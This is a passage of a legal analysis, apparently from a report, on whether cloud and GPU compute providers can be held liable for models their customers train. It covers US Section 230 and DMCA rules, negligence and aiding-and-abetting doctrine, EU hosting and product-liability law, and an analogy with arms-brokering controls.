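Section 230 has fewer conditions and a wider reach. The U.S. Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* covers any service that "provides or enables computer access by multiple users to a computer server", as a GPU cloud does. Masnick (2026), in *copyright alliance*, a collection of Techdirt posts, notes that cloud services rely on the same protection as social networks.

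The protection is narrower than this definition. A court may not treat the provider as "the publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. If someone uses the altered model from Case 1 to injure a stranger, the victim might sue the small GPU cloud. If the cloud also hosted the public download page, the victim would be suing it for publishing its customer's model, and section 230 would probably block the claim. If the customer published the weights elsewhere, the victim would have to argue that the cloud was careless to rent out the chips without checks, which doesn't require treating the cloud as a publisher.

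In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court allowed a similar distinction. Parents sued the company behind Snapchat after a fatal high-speed crash, blaming a filter that let users display how fast they were travelling. The court held that section 230 didn't apply, because the parents objected to the product's design and not to anything a user had posted. A claim against a compute provider can likewise involve publication without treating the provider as the publisher. The provider could still reasonably argue, about the cause of the injury, that its chips did no harm until the customer published something.

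The information must also come from someone else, and the provider must not have helped to create or develop it, even "in part". Courts usually ask whether the provider contributed to whatever makes the information unlawful. Renting out ordinary chips doesn't, although a literal reading of the statute might exclude every model, because the provider's chips calculated the weights. Amazon's engineers, who help Anthropic's models run faster, would also have a good defence under the courts' usual test, but a weaker one if they had helped to choose the unlawful content.

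A second part of section 230 protects providers from customers' claims for damages when they act in good faith to restrict access to material they consider "otherwise objectionable". This should help a cloud provider that deletes a harmful model from its disks, but it less clearly covers a refusal to rent chips to someone who hasn't yet produced any material.

Section 230 became less useful in August 2026, when the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled that it is a defence against liability and not an immunity from being sued. Masnick and Beadon (2026), in the Techdirt collection *section 230*, object that the law's main benefit was to end bad cases as early as possible. A provider can still ask a judge to dismiss a claim, but if the judge refuses, it may have to go to trial before it can appeal. For a small cloud provider that earned about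 $600 from the customer, legal fees could be a bigger threat than liability.

### How involved can a European provider be?

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) gives cloud computing as an example of hosting in its recitals. That helps compute providers, since cloud customers commonly process data as well as store it. But Article 6 exempts the provider from liability only for "the information stored" at the customer's request. This wording fits a claim about a dataset or a set of weights on the provider's disks, but it may not fit a claim that the provider helped to train a dangerous model. If it does not, national law would decide whether the provider is liable.

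The exemption also depends on the host being neutral. The Court of Justice of the EU developed this condition, often called the active-role test, under an older directive with nearly the same hosting rule. In *Google France* (2010), trade mark owners complained that Google let advertisers use their brands as search keywords. The Court held that a host keeps its protection if its role is technical, automatic and passive, so that it neither knows nor controls the data it stores. Charging for the service didn't make Google's role active, but helping to write the advertisements might.

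*L'Oréal v eBay* (2011) made a similar distinction. A marketplace could store offers, set its terms and take a fee without losing protection, but it lost protection for particular offers if it helped sellers promote them or improve their presentation. In *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), the Court held that automatic indexing, search and recommendations didn't by themselves make a video platform active. The platform lost protection only if it knew about specific illegal content, and not merely because it used software to detect infringement.

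The GPU cloud in Case 1 is about as passive as a host can be. Case 2 is harder because Amazon's engineers give Anthropic far more help than eBay gives a typical seller. But the test is whether the provider knows or controls the customer's information, and an engineer can make a training run faster without learning which books are in the data. If the engineers reviewed the dataset or helped to select it, Amazon would be more like the marketplace that rewrites its sellers' offers. The Digital Services Act also denies the exemption to a provider that deliberately collaborates with a customer in illegal activity, or whose customer acts under its authority or control. A minority shareholding wouldn't normally give a provider that much control, but a contract might.

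A ruling in December 2025 narrowed the exemption in a different way. An unknown person had posted a false advertisement on a Romanian marketplace saying that a woman offered sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. The operator, Russmedia, took it down soon after she complained, but other sites had already copied it. The Court of Justice of the EU (2025) held that Russmedia was a "controller" of the personal data in the advertisement, meaning that it shared responsibility for how and why the data was used. The law firm Heuking explains in *CJEU denies hosting safe harbour for GDPR infringements* (2026) that a controller can't use the hosting exemption to escape its duties under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

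WSGR Data Advisor's *CJEU Rules on Online Marketplaces Liability for User Content Under the GDPR* (2025) calls the ruling a departure from long-standing case law, because marketplaces now have to check some advertisements before publishing them. The ruling could matter for AI, since training data scraped from the web contains many personal details. A compute provider that becomes a controller of that data can't rely on the hosting exemption against a privacy claim.

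Most compute providers won't be controllers, though. Agence Europe's *CJEU rules that an advertising website can be held responsible* reports that the Court saw Russmedia as playing an active role in processing the data, and Russmedia's terms let it reuse the advertisements for its own purposes. A GPU cloud normally handles data only on its customer's instructions, which makes it a "processor" with lighter duties, such as keeping the data secure. A partner that decides with the developer what the data is for is at greater risk of being a controller.

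### Can a government order providers to look?

Article 8 of the Digital Services Act bans general monitoring duties, so EU governments can't require a host to watch everything its customers store or to search actively for signs of illegal activity. The Court of Justice applied the older version of this rule in 2011. It held that EU law forbade a Belgian court's order requiring an internet provider to filter all its customers' traffic for pirated music, at the provider's own expense and with no time limit.

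By the same reasoning, a government couldn't order every cloud provider to scan customers' disks for Books3. It could probably still require providers to record how many chips each customer rents, because those records are the provider's own and reveal little about what the customer has stored. Power readings are harder to classify if the provider uses them to infer what a customer is doing.

Courts can order a host to remove specific unlawful content. In a 2019 case against Facebook, the Court allowed such orders to cover identical copies of an unlawful post, and copies with equivalent wording, so long as the host didn't have to make its own assessment of them. A host could find identical copies of a model by comparing digital fingerprints of the files. But changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, and deciding whether a retrained version is equivalent requires the kind of assessment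 that the Court said hosts shouldn't have to make.

US law gives legislators more freedom. Providers don't have to monitor their services to keep the Section 512 safe harbour, but that section doesn't stop Congress from creating a separate duty to monitor, although the Constitution might, for the reasons Lu gives.

A hosting provider doesn't lose its exemption under the Digital Services Act merely because it voluntarily investigates, in good faith, whether it is storing illegal content. It must still act on what it finds, so a provider that discovers a pirated dataset and leaves it in place is worse off than one that never looked.

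### What would removing a model involve?

Notice and removal is simple for an uploaded film. The copyright owner tells the host, the host takes the film down, and the public can no longer watch it there. For a model, the result of a notice depends mostly on when it arrives.

Before or during training, the provider could delete the dataset or suspend the customer's account. Either would normally stop the job, because the training software needs a steady supply of data. Deleting the dataset after training leaves the model unchanged, so the provider would also have to delete the weights. This removes only the provider's copy, so it achieves nothing once the customer has published the weights.

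In Case 1, nobody outside knew about the one-day job, so nobody could have sent a notice while it was running. A complaint a week later might reach the GPU cloud after it had wiped the disks for the next customer. A notice to the website that hosts the download would be much more effective, but removal there only slows the spread. In 2023, after the weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked, Meta used a DMCA notice to get a tool for downloading them removed from the code-sharing site GitHub, but people kept sharing the weights by other routes.

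The complaint in Case 1 might not qualify as a notice. In the US, Section 512 notices are for copyright infringement, and a model without safeguards doesn't necessarily infringe anyone's copyright. The original developer might say that the customer broke its licence, but lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects weights, since software calculates them. In the EU, anyone can notify a host about any kind of illegal content, but the notice gives the host knowledge only if a careful host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A complaint that a model will answer dangerous questions wouldn't normally meet that standard, because publishing such a model is legal in most places.

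EU hosts have duties that apply whether or not they want the exemption. Every hosting service, however small, must give people an easy way to send notices and alert the authorities if it learns of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Fines can reach 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. A GPU cloud with European customers would have to report evidence of a planned attack that it found in a support request, though it would have no general duty to search for such evidence.

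Removal is also a much less precise remedy for models than for films. A video site can delete one clip and leave the rest. Deleting one book from a dataset like Books3 is easy before training, but afterwards a provider can't reliably remove it from the model's weights. If the book's author complains, the provider would have to remove the whole model, including what it learned from licensed books and public-domain text, or leave it all in place.

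Mistakes would therefore be expensive. Under section 512, a customer who disputes a notice can send a counter-notice, and the provider must restore the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the copyright owner sues. If a disputed notice stopped a run on 3,250 chips and the customer had to keep paying $2.74 per chip-hour, a wait of ten business days would cost about $3 million. The customer can claim damages from someone who knowingly sent a false notice, but not from someone who made an honest mistake. The provider is safe either way if it acted in good faith and followed the procedure, so it has little reason to question a doubtful notice, and innocent customers again bear the costs of over-refusal.

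### Do US providers still have a reason to act on notices?

Before *Cox*, a provider that ignored a detailed notice risked contributory liability, and the safe harbour could protect it. Providers have less need of that protection now that knowledge alone doesn't make them liable. Mass Law Blog argues that the Supreme Court has removed the "stick" that made providers comply, so that a provider can ignore even clear evidence of infringement as long as it doesn't promote the infringement. IPWatchdog's *The Real-World Implications of the Supreme Court’s Cox Decision* (2026), written from the copyright owners' side, raises a particular concern about new AI intermediaries. It argues that established platforms have brands and advertisers to protect, but a newcomer might see ignoring infringement as a competitive advantage.

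Cotropia and Gibson (2026), in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, reply that the DMCA was never meant to define liability. They argue that Congress wanted to protect providers that met its conditions and let the courts decide whether other providers were liable, which is what the Supreme Court did. They accept that the ruling is clearer for internet access providers than for companies that host content. Bloomberg Government's *Cox’s Supreme Court Win Damaging—Not Fatal—to Copyright Owners* quotes Suzanne Hengl, a lawyer who doubts that ignoring notices is now safe, because Justice Thomas chose to describe Cox's efforts against infringement. IPWatchdog's *The Register of Copyrights Is Wrong About Cox v. Sony* (2026) also denies that the ruling dismantled cooperation between providers and copyright owners.

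The guest post on Eric Goldman's blog gives the best reason for a host to keep complying with the safe harbour's conditions. *Cox* limits liability only for contributory infringement, so a host may still face direct liability for copies on its own servers, or vicarious liability. Neither requires intent, and the safe harbour covers both.

The safe harbour can limit vicarious liability because courts have read "control" more narrowly under section 512 than in ordinary vicarious claims. A provider loses the safe harbour if it profits directly from infringement that it has the "right and ability to control", which is nearly the definition of vicarious infringement. Digital Law Online concludes that the safe harbour is available only to companies that aren't vicarious infringers, but it also quotes a Senate committee that expected the rule to limit vicarious claims. Later courts held that control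 under section 512 requires "something more" than the ability to remove material, since every host that complies with a notice has that ability. For ordinary vicarious liability, most courts have accepted the power to end a user's access as control.

A GPU cloud that can close accounts but has no say in what its customers train might therefore have enough control for vicarious liability but too little to lose the safe harbour. Many GPU clouds are probably in this position. If a court also found that such a cloud profited directly from the infringement, the safe harbour could save it from damages, at least for the stored files. Registering an agent and answering notices costs little, so a cloud would be unwise to stop doing either. This argument helps a close partner like Microsoft less, because its contracts may give it the "something more" needed to lose the safe harbour.

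The threat of liability was an imperfect incentive even before the ruling, since Cox closed few accounts despite the many notices it received. But Cox was an internet access provider, and access providers can't remove files from their customers' computers. Hosts had, and still have, more to gain from the safe harbour than access providers do.

Congress may change the rules. In May 2026 Shira Perlmutter, who heads the US Copyright Office, told senators that *Cox* had left "a bit of a hole in the law". Donaldson (2026) reports in *Can Congress Fill the Cox v. Sony-Sized Hole in Copyright Law?* that she also mentioned court orders against providers that have done nothing wrong. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could first check whether providers are abandoning the DMCA and, if they are, make some of its conditions compulsory.

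Members of both chambers have also introduced bills that would let courts order internet providers to block foreign piracy sites, according to Law360's *Bipartisan Legislation Floated To Fight Foreign-Website Piracy*. Blocking might make it harder for a developer to download pirated books, but it would not affect copies the developer had already uploaded to a rented cluster.

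## Can people harmed by a released model sue the company that supplied the chips?

Section 230 might not block a claim that a small GPU cloud was careless to rent chips to the customer in Case 1, who removed a model's safeguards and published the result. But the victim still needs a law that makes the cloud liable. In the United States, the main candidates are negligence and aiding and abetting. In the European Union, new rules on defective products apply from 9 December 2026. A provider would probably win under all of these laws if it knew nothing in particular about its customer, but it might lose, most likely in negligence, if it ignored a specific warning.

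### What would a victim have to prove?

To win a negligence claim, the victim must show that the provider owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of damage. Och (2026) notes in *Negligence & AI* that people suing over AI increasingly choose negligence because it is flexible.

The type of harm rules out many victims' claims. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that everyone has a general duty not to carelessly injure people or damage property, but only limited duties to avoid causing emotional or reputational harm. If a cyberattack shuts down a hospital's equipment and a patient dies, the general duty covers the harm. It probably doesn't cover a pensioner who loses her savings to a fraudster, because US courts rarely allow negligence claims between strangers for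 purely financial losses. A woman whose face someone puts into sexual images may have a strong claim against that person, but a weaker one against a company that only supplied the chips.

The provider's best defence is probably that it owed the victim no duty of care. People must take care in their own actions, but they generally have no duty to control others unless they have a special relationship with them, as a prison has with its inmates. The victim would argue that the provider was careless in renting out its equipment, while the provider would answer that the claim is really about its failure to stop a customer.

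In *Doe v. GTE* (2003), a federal appeals court in Chicago held that a web host had no duty to protect a group of college athletes from its customers. The customers had sold videos of the athletes, secretly filmed in changing rooms. The athletes won a judgment of more than $500 million against the sellers but had little hope of collecting it, so they sought damages from the host. The court was interpreting state law, so courts in other states could disagree.

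To decide whether a defendant breached its duty, some courts and scholars compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. On this view, a defendant is careless if:

cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the harm

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) uses a version of this formula but notes that scholars disagree about it. If a one-day rental causes $100 of damage on average, as in the earlier example, a $200 review of each customer would cost more than the damage it could prevent, so skipping the review wouldn't be careless under the formula.

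Courts also consider statutes and industry standards. Van der Merwe and colleagues say that breaking a safety statute or ignoring normal industry practice is strong evidence of carelessness. A law requiring providers to check their customers could therefore help injured people sue, if a court decided the law aimed to protect them from this kind of harm.

Causation is hard to prove. The victim has to trace the attack to the altered model, and the model to the cloud provider's chips. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that someone whose bank login is stolen may never learn that AI was involved. The victim must also show that the harm wouldn't have happened if the provider had taken care, and the provider can reply that a customer it refused would have gone elsewhere.

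Finally, after the rental, the customer chose to publish the harmful version and a stranger chose to attack the hospital. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, modern courts tend to excuse a defendant only if it couldn't have foreseen such misuse. Experts' public warnings about AI make misuse easier to foresee, but courts sometimes call harm unforeseeable because they think liability would be unfair. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* suggests that a developer could blame a user who tricks its model into ignoring its safeguards. A compute provider, which is further removed from the harm, could make the same argument.

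### Supplying equipment to the wrong person

Negligent entrustment is a form of negligence that avoids much of the dispute about duty. It means supplying something to someone the supplier knows, or has reason to know, is likely to use it dangerously. The usual example is lending a car to a drunk friend. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), the Florida Supreme Court held that a shop could be liable for selling a rifle to a drunk man, who then shot his former girlfriend. The shop was itself at fault for selling him the rifle, so his crime alone didn't shield it from liability.

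A victim in Case 1 would need evidence that the cloud provider had reason to suspect this particular customer, not just that it knew a few of its customers were probably dangerous. The rule also traditionally concerns physical objects and physical injuries, so the pensioner couldn't use it.

The athletes in *Doe v. GTE* also claimed negligent entrustment, but the court rejected the claim because the host had supplied a service and hadn't entrusted its computers to anyone. A GPU cloud often gives a customer control of an entire machine, so a court might see that rental as closer to lending a car. But chips lead to harm less directly than a rifle, which can kill someone on the day it is sold. The chips produce only a file, which somebody else then has to misuse.

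### How much help counts as aiding and abetting?

In 2017, a gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people at a nightclub in Istanbul. The family of one victim sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a US law that covers anyone who aids an act of terrorism by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family alleged that the companies had known for years that ISIS used their platforms to recruit and raise money, and that their algorithms had recommended ISIS videos. In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the companies.

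The Court relied on a 1983 case about Linda Hamilton, who kept the books for a burglar and helped him sell what he stole. She was liable for a killing he committed during a burglary, although she wasn't there and apparently didn't know about it. Under the test from her case, a helper is liable only if someone committed a wrong, the helper was generally aware of its part in something unlawful, and it knowingly gave substantial help with the wrong itself. Courts weigh knowledge and help together, so a defendant that gave slight or distant help is liable only if strong evidence shows that it meant to take part.

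The family failed to show that the companies had knowingly given substantial help. The companies had treated ISIS like their billions of other users, and nothing suggested that the gunman had used their platforms to plan the attack. The Court also found no duty requiring communications companies to cut off customers they discover breaking the law. Even if there were such a duty, the Court said, failing to meet it wouldn't turn such distant inaction into substantial help.

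The justices left open that a company might be liable if it provides a routine service in an unusual way, or sells a terrorist group "such dangerous wares" that an attack is foreseeable. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson added that the ruling was narrow and that its general principles might not apply in other contexts. The terrorism law covers only attacks linked to groups that the US government has officially listed as terrorist organizations, so most people harmed by a released model would have to sue under state law. State courts can follow *Taamneh* but don't have to.

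Two years later, the Court applied the same principles in a case about guns. Mexico had sued seven American gun makers, alleging that they kept supplying dealers who they knew were selling to drug cartels. A 2005 federal law shields gun companies from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products, so Mexico had to show that the makers had helped dealers break the law. The Court unanimously ruled against Mexico. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that Mexico hadn't identified any of the dealers or a single illegal sale, according to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025). The makers sold through independent distributors and treated suspect dealers like everyone else. They could have done more to find the bad dealers, but the Court held that failing to do so wasn't aiding and abetting.

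Kagan contrasted the gun makers with Direct Sales, a mail-order pharmacy whose criminal conviction the Court upheld in 1943. Direct Sales sold a small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain morphine tablets a month, at least 300 times what an average doctor needed. It gave him special discounts on his largest orders and used high-pressure sales methods. The Bureau of Narcotics had already warned the company that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a supplier.

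Congress has not given compute providers immunity like that in the gun law. The Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (2025) quotes Senator Dianne Feinstein, who called that law "an immunity no other industry in America has today". We therefore can't infer from Mexico's defeat whether a careless chip supplier is liable in negligence.

### Would a written warning make a difference?

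In one version of Case 1, the cloud provider takes the customer's payment and hears nothing more until the police contact it. In another, the original developer's security team emails the provider the day before the training job, naming the account and linking to posts in which the customer promises a model that will help people attack hospitals. Nobody at the provider replies, and the job goes ahead.

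| What the victim has to show | No warning | Ignored email |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud owed a duty | Unlikely | Disputed, but easier to argue |
| The cloud was careless | Difficult | Fairly easy |
| The cloud could foresee the harm | Only in general terms | Yes, from this customer |
| Refusing the customer would have prevented the harm | Difficult | Still difficult |
| Negligent entrustment | Fails | Possible for physical injury |
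| Aiding and abetting | Fails | Probably fails without more |

The email makes the biggest difference to breach. If it raises the probability of $1 million of damage from one in 10,000 to one in ten, the expected harm rises from $100 to $100,000. Even if nine in ten refused customers succeeded elsewhere, refusing this one would prevent $10,000 of expected harm. Refusing would cost the cloud provider $100 in profit and, with a 90% chance that the customer is innocent, would cost the customer an average of $4,500 (90% of a $5,000 loss), for a total of $4,600. Pausing the job to ask a few questions would cost even less.

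But those figures could defeat the claim on causation. In a US civil trial, the victim must usually prove that the defendant's carelessness more likely than not caused the injury. If a refusal had only a one in ten chance of stopping the customer, the cloud provider was careless to ignore the email but probably didn't cause the injury. A victim would have a stronger case with evidence that this customer had few alternatives, for example because other providers had already banned them.

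For an aiding-and-abetting claim, the email establishes the knowledge that the family in *Taamneh* couldn't show. But the cloud provider's help was ordinary. It rented out eight chips at the normal price, whereas Direct Sales gave discounts and pushed for larger orders. A court would probably want more than silence, such as an employee advising the customer to open a new account under another name. The customer must also have committed a wrong that the provider could assist, and publishing a model without safeguards is legal in most places. The claim would be stronger if the customer had carried out the attack personally.

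If the cloud provider were warned only that some unnamed customers are removing safeguards, it would be in much the same position as the gun makers. A precise warning that arrives a week after the training job can't help this victim's case, although it could matter if the provider rents to the same customer again.

### Is training compute a product under EU law?

Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a victim has to show that a product was defective and caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. Courts can presume the defect or the causal link if it is likely but too technically complex to prove fully. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Rules from 1985 still apply to earlier products.

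According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, member states must put the directive into national law by the same date. Private parties normally can't sue each other under a directive until that happens, so victims in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on its existing law.

The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether people download it or use it through the cloud. The developer counts as its manufacturer. So does anyone who substantially modifies a product and puts it on the market, which could include someone who fine-tunes a model. However, the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so the customer in Case 1, who gave the altered model away, might be exempt. The original developer could argue that the defect appeared only after the release and outside its control, which could leave the victim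 with no manufacturer to sue.

The directive doesn't mention training compute, and compute doesn't fit its categories well. It defines a component as an item, raw material or related service that is part of a product or connected to it. Chips don't become part of the model they train, just as a lathe doesn't become part of the car it helps to make. A victim could argue that compute is like electricity, which the directive counts as a product even though factories use it up in production. But legislators named electricity and not computing, and they wrote that the directive shouldn't apply to services as such.

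A related service is a digital service without which a product can't perform one of its functions, such as live traffic data for a navigation system. Training doesn't meet this definition, because the finished model works without further training. Running the model might meet it, since a health monitor that sends its readings to a model in the cloud stops working properly when the provider switches off the chips. The directive excludes internet access because a manufacturer can't control it. A cloud company might ask for the same exclusion, but that would be harder to justify because the manufacturer chooses its cloud company and can negotiate the terms.

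Even if compute were a component, the provider would be liable only if the component was defective. Chips that correctly carry out a customer's harmful instructions are working as they should. A victim would have a better argument if a faulty chip had silently corrupted the weights of a medical model.

Under the directive, individuals can claim compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or violations of privacy on their own. The pensioner would again get nothing, and the woman in the sexual images could claim only if she had suffered a medically recognised psychological injury.

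Providers that also sell models are more exposed to liability. A company that puts its own name on a model counts as a manufacturer, and one that brings a foreign model to the EU market may be liable as an importer. A distributor can be liable if no responsible company in the EU can be identified and the distributor doesn't name one, or its own supplier, within a month of a victim's request. Amazon could face such claims for selling access to Claude, but probably not for supplying the chips that trained it. A company liable under the directive can't reduce what it owes the victim by blaming a criminal who exploited the defect.

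### Dividing liability along the supply chain

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) lists a cloud provider among those who might share responsibility for an AI agent's actions, along with the model maker, the company that deployed the agent and the user. Legal scholars and legislators have paid more attention to the other three. Van der Merwe and colleagues explicitly left compute providers for future work. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes a new Colorado law that divides fault among developers and deployers in some discrimination cases.

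*Mapping AI Policy* (2026) starts from the principle that whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply should be liable for it, and suggests that for deliberate misuse this may be the user. It also warns that controls early in the supply chain restrict legitimate uses along with harmful ones, because the same capability can be used to write a phishing email or an honest advertisement. But it says controlling compute is more useful when wrongdoers are anonymous or abroad. This supports giving providers some role in prevention, but it gives weaker support for making them pay damages, since a provider can't cheaply prevent misuse it can't see.

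*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes holding each company liable for the layer it controls. This requires knowing which layer failed, which may be difficult. Hopkins and Klyman (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, argue that AI supply chains are not modular enough to make failures easy to isolate. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that no company in the chain has a complete picture of the system.

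The rules for collecting damages may matter as much to a provider as how courts divide fault. Suppose an attack causes $10 million of damage, and a jury puts 5 per cent of the fault on the cloud provider and 95 per cent on a customer nobody can find. If each defendant pays only its own share, the provider owes $500,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full $10 million from the provider. US states differ on when they allow this. *Mapping AI Policy* suggests that joint and several liability may suit material that is harmful in any context, such as sexual images of children. If that liability extended to compute providers, even a small share of fault could bankrupt a small provider.

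In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued the maker of a chatbot and Google after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She said Google had supplied the chatbot's maker with cloud computing, money, staff and technology. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* reports that a federal judge let her product liability claims go ahead in May 2025. The judge let her pursue Google both as a maker of a component and for aiding and abetting. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether supplying the computing alone would have been enough to make Google liable. It is unclear whether anyone has sued a company over this kind of harm solely for supplying compute.

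## Is supplying compute like brokering arms?

Someone who sues a compute provider over a released model has to show an injury and trace it to a particular rental. A prosecutor in an arms-brokering case doesn't have to prove an injury, because brokering law punishes people for arranging weapons deals without permission, even if they never own the weapons and the weapons never hurt anyone. A similar law for compute would let a government act against a careless provider before anyone was harmed. Whether that would make sense depends on how similar renting out chips is to arranging a weapons deal.

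### Why governments regulate brokers

Suppose a militia in country A wants 5,000 rifles. A dealer with an office in country B finds a seller in country C, agrees a price and books a ship from C to A. Even if country B has strict export controls, they don't apply, because the rifles never enter the country. *The Arms Trade Treaty* (Giezendanner, Mensah Sackey and colleagues, 2025) describes this gap as an apparent blind spot that governments have examined more closely since the 1990s, when conflicts in Angola and West Africa drew attention to arms brokers.

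In 2007, government experts reporting to the United Nations defined a small-arms broker as an intermediary who brings parties together and "arranges or facilitates a potential transaction" for some benefit. The word "potential" means the deal doesn't have to go through. The experts also recognised that some dealers own the weapons and keep them in a foreign warehouse, and they didn't want dealers to use ownership to avoid the rules.

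A weapons deal may also need shipping, loans, insurance and storage. Giezendanner and colleagues class these services as "closely associated" with brokering but separate from its core, though they accept that the distinction is often unclear in practice.

### What the rules require

Article 10 of the Arms Trade Treaty requires each member country to regulate brokering under its jurisdiction, which it may do by making brokers register or get written permission first. The treaty doesn't define brokering, so each country decides what to control. The treaty has 116 parties and covers eight categories of weapons, from battle tanks to small arms, which the International Committee of the Red Cross lists in its treaty database.

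National and European rules are more specific. The table compares the US State Department's *22 CFR Part 129*, the brokering part of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, with the Council of the European Union's *Council Common Position 2003/468/CFSP* (2003) and the UK government's *Export Control Order 2008* (2008):

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
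| What is controlled? | Weapons and military services on US lists, whatever their origin | Items on the EU's common military list | Three categories of goods, but not software or technology |
| Which acts count? | Acting on behalf of another to facilitate manufacture or transfer | Arranging transfers between foreign countries, or selling one's own weapons between them | Supplying, agreeing to supply or promoting supply between foreign countries |
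| What permission does a broker need? | Yearly registration, plus approval for all foreign weapons and some American ones | A licence for each transaction | A licence, except for the worst goods, which are banned |
| Does the law apply abroad? | Yes, to US persons and the foreign companies they own or control | Member states may choose | Yes, for the two stricter categories and for embargoed destinations |
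| What is the penalty? | Up to 20 years in prison for a wilful breach | Member states decide, but must include criminal penalties | Up to ten years in prison for knowing evasion |

In the United States, a single deal is enough to make someone a broker. To get approval, brokers must describe the weapons, estimate their number and value, and say who will use them and for what. They must also report each year on everyone who took part in their deals and what those people earned. Nobody under US jurisdiction may propose a deal involving an embargoed country without approval, which the State Department normally refuses.

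Part 129 excludes people who provide only administrative services, such as office space, translation or legal advice. Banks, insurers and carriers are also exempt if they do nothing beyond their usual business, but a bank that helps to arrange a weapons deal has to register. The US State Department narrowed the definition of brokering in its *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2013), after 27 of the 31 parties that commented on an earlier draft were worried about the definition's scope. The department estimated that about 1,300 registered brokers would no longer need to register.

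In the UK, whether arms trade controls cover a business that helps with a deal depends on the weapon. The UK government's *Export controls* guidance lists even finance, transport and advertising among the banned activities for category A goods, which include cluster munitions and electric-shock belts. For category B goods, which include small arms, tanks and shoulder-fired missiles, a carrier that arranges the shipment needs a licence, but a bank that only lends money doesn't. For category C, which covers other military goods, a carrier that only provides transport is also exempt.

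### Sixteen years for ten deals, one of them completed

On 23 September 2026, a London judge sentenced David Greenhalgh, a 68-year-old British arms broker, to 16 years in prison. The Jerusalem Post's *British arms broker sentenced to 16 years over banned weapons deals*, a Reuters report, says he and Christos Farmakis, a Greek national, arranged to sell fighter jets to Libya during its civil war. They also broke arms embargoes by setting up deals for Iran, Iraq and Syria. A jury convicted Greenhalgh of ten offences, but prosecutors said only one involved weapons the pair supplied, a formerly Ukrainian anti-aircraft missile system that went to South Sudan.

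US prosecutors don't need a completed sale either. In October, the US Department of Justice announced a five-year sentence for Sasa Micev, who had pleaded guilty to conspiring and attempting to broker anti-aircraft missiles (*Bosnian National Sentenced for Violating International Sanctions Against North Korea*, 2026).

This makes brokering law very different from negligence. Even if the small GPU cloud in Case 1 ignored an email warning about its customer, a victim suing for negligence would struggle to prove causation. Under a law modelled on the UK's trade controls, the cloud could commit an offence by renting out the chips when it had "reason to believe" they would be used for a prohibited model, whether or not anyone could prove that the rental caused harm.

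But severe penalties don't help much if the authorities rarely discover the crime. Greenhalgh's offences began in 2009, and the authorities didn't arrest Farmakis until 2016. Farmakis had been arranging deals through his work email at a government-funded business agency, and the account forwarded a message to his boss. An illegal chip rental might be just as hard to discover, because the provider, the customer and any agent would all have reasons to keep quiet.

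### What compute has in common with the arms trade

An arms broker can be held responsible for a deal even if it never held the weapons. A compute provider similarly helps customers train models that it doesn't own. However, a broker normally knows what it is selling. Greenhalgh knew that he was dealing in missiles, whereas a GPU cloud may not know whether its customer is training a medical model or removing the safeguards from a chatbot. Brokering law therefore gives a good reason to reject a provider's defence that it didn't own the model, but a weaker reason to reject the defence that it couldn't have known what the customer was doing.

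Ordinary export controls can also miss compute supplied across borders. In Case 3, only data crosses a border, and the provider may have its headquarters in yet another country. Customs officers in the provider's home country have nothing to inspect, just as customs officers in country B never see the rifles.

The third similarity is that the harm is hard to undo. Governments require a licence before a weapons deal because they can seldom get the weapons back afterwards. Model weights are even harder to recover, because one copy can become thousands overnight. This is a reason to check customers before they train models for open-weight release. The reason is weaker in Case 2, where the developer keeps its weights private and the provider can still switch off the chips.

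### Is the provider acting for someone else?

Part 129 defines brokering as "any action on behalf of another to facilitate the manufacture" or transfer of a controlled item. Supplying compute seems to facilitate manufacture, since developers make models by training them. But a GPU cloud provider sells its own service under its own contract. It doesn't introduce a seller to a buyer, and in Case 1 there is no buyer because the customer gives the model away.

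Selling your own service can still be a way of acting on behalf of a customer. Banks lend their own money and shipping companies sell space on their own ships, yet Part 129 lists finance and transport among the activities that can count as brokering. It then exempts businesses that only provide those services. A provider that only rents out chips seems to deserve the same treatment as a bank that makes an ordinary loan, but compute isn't among the exempt services. Legislators who copied Part 129 would have to add it or explain why chips are different.

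The EU definition also includes people who sell their own weapons from one foreign country to another. A Japanese provider that owns chips in Indonesia and rents them to a Chinese company looks a little like such a dealer, except that the chips stay in Indonesia instead of going to the customer. Some analysts cited by Giezendanner and colleagues think that even the dealer isn't strictly a broker, since brokering means mediating between other people.

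Amazon rents chips to Anthropic. It also sells access to Claude to its own cloud customers, so it connects the model's developer with buyers. If Claude were on an arms list, those sales would be much closer to brokering than supplying training compute is.

### What would be on the list?

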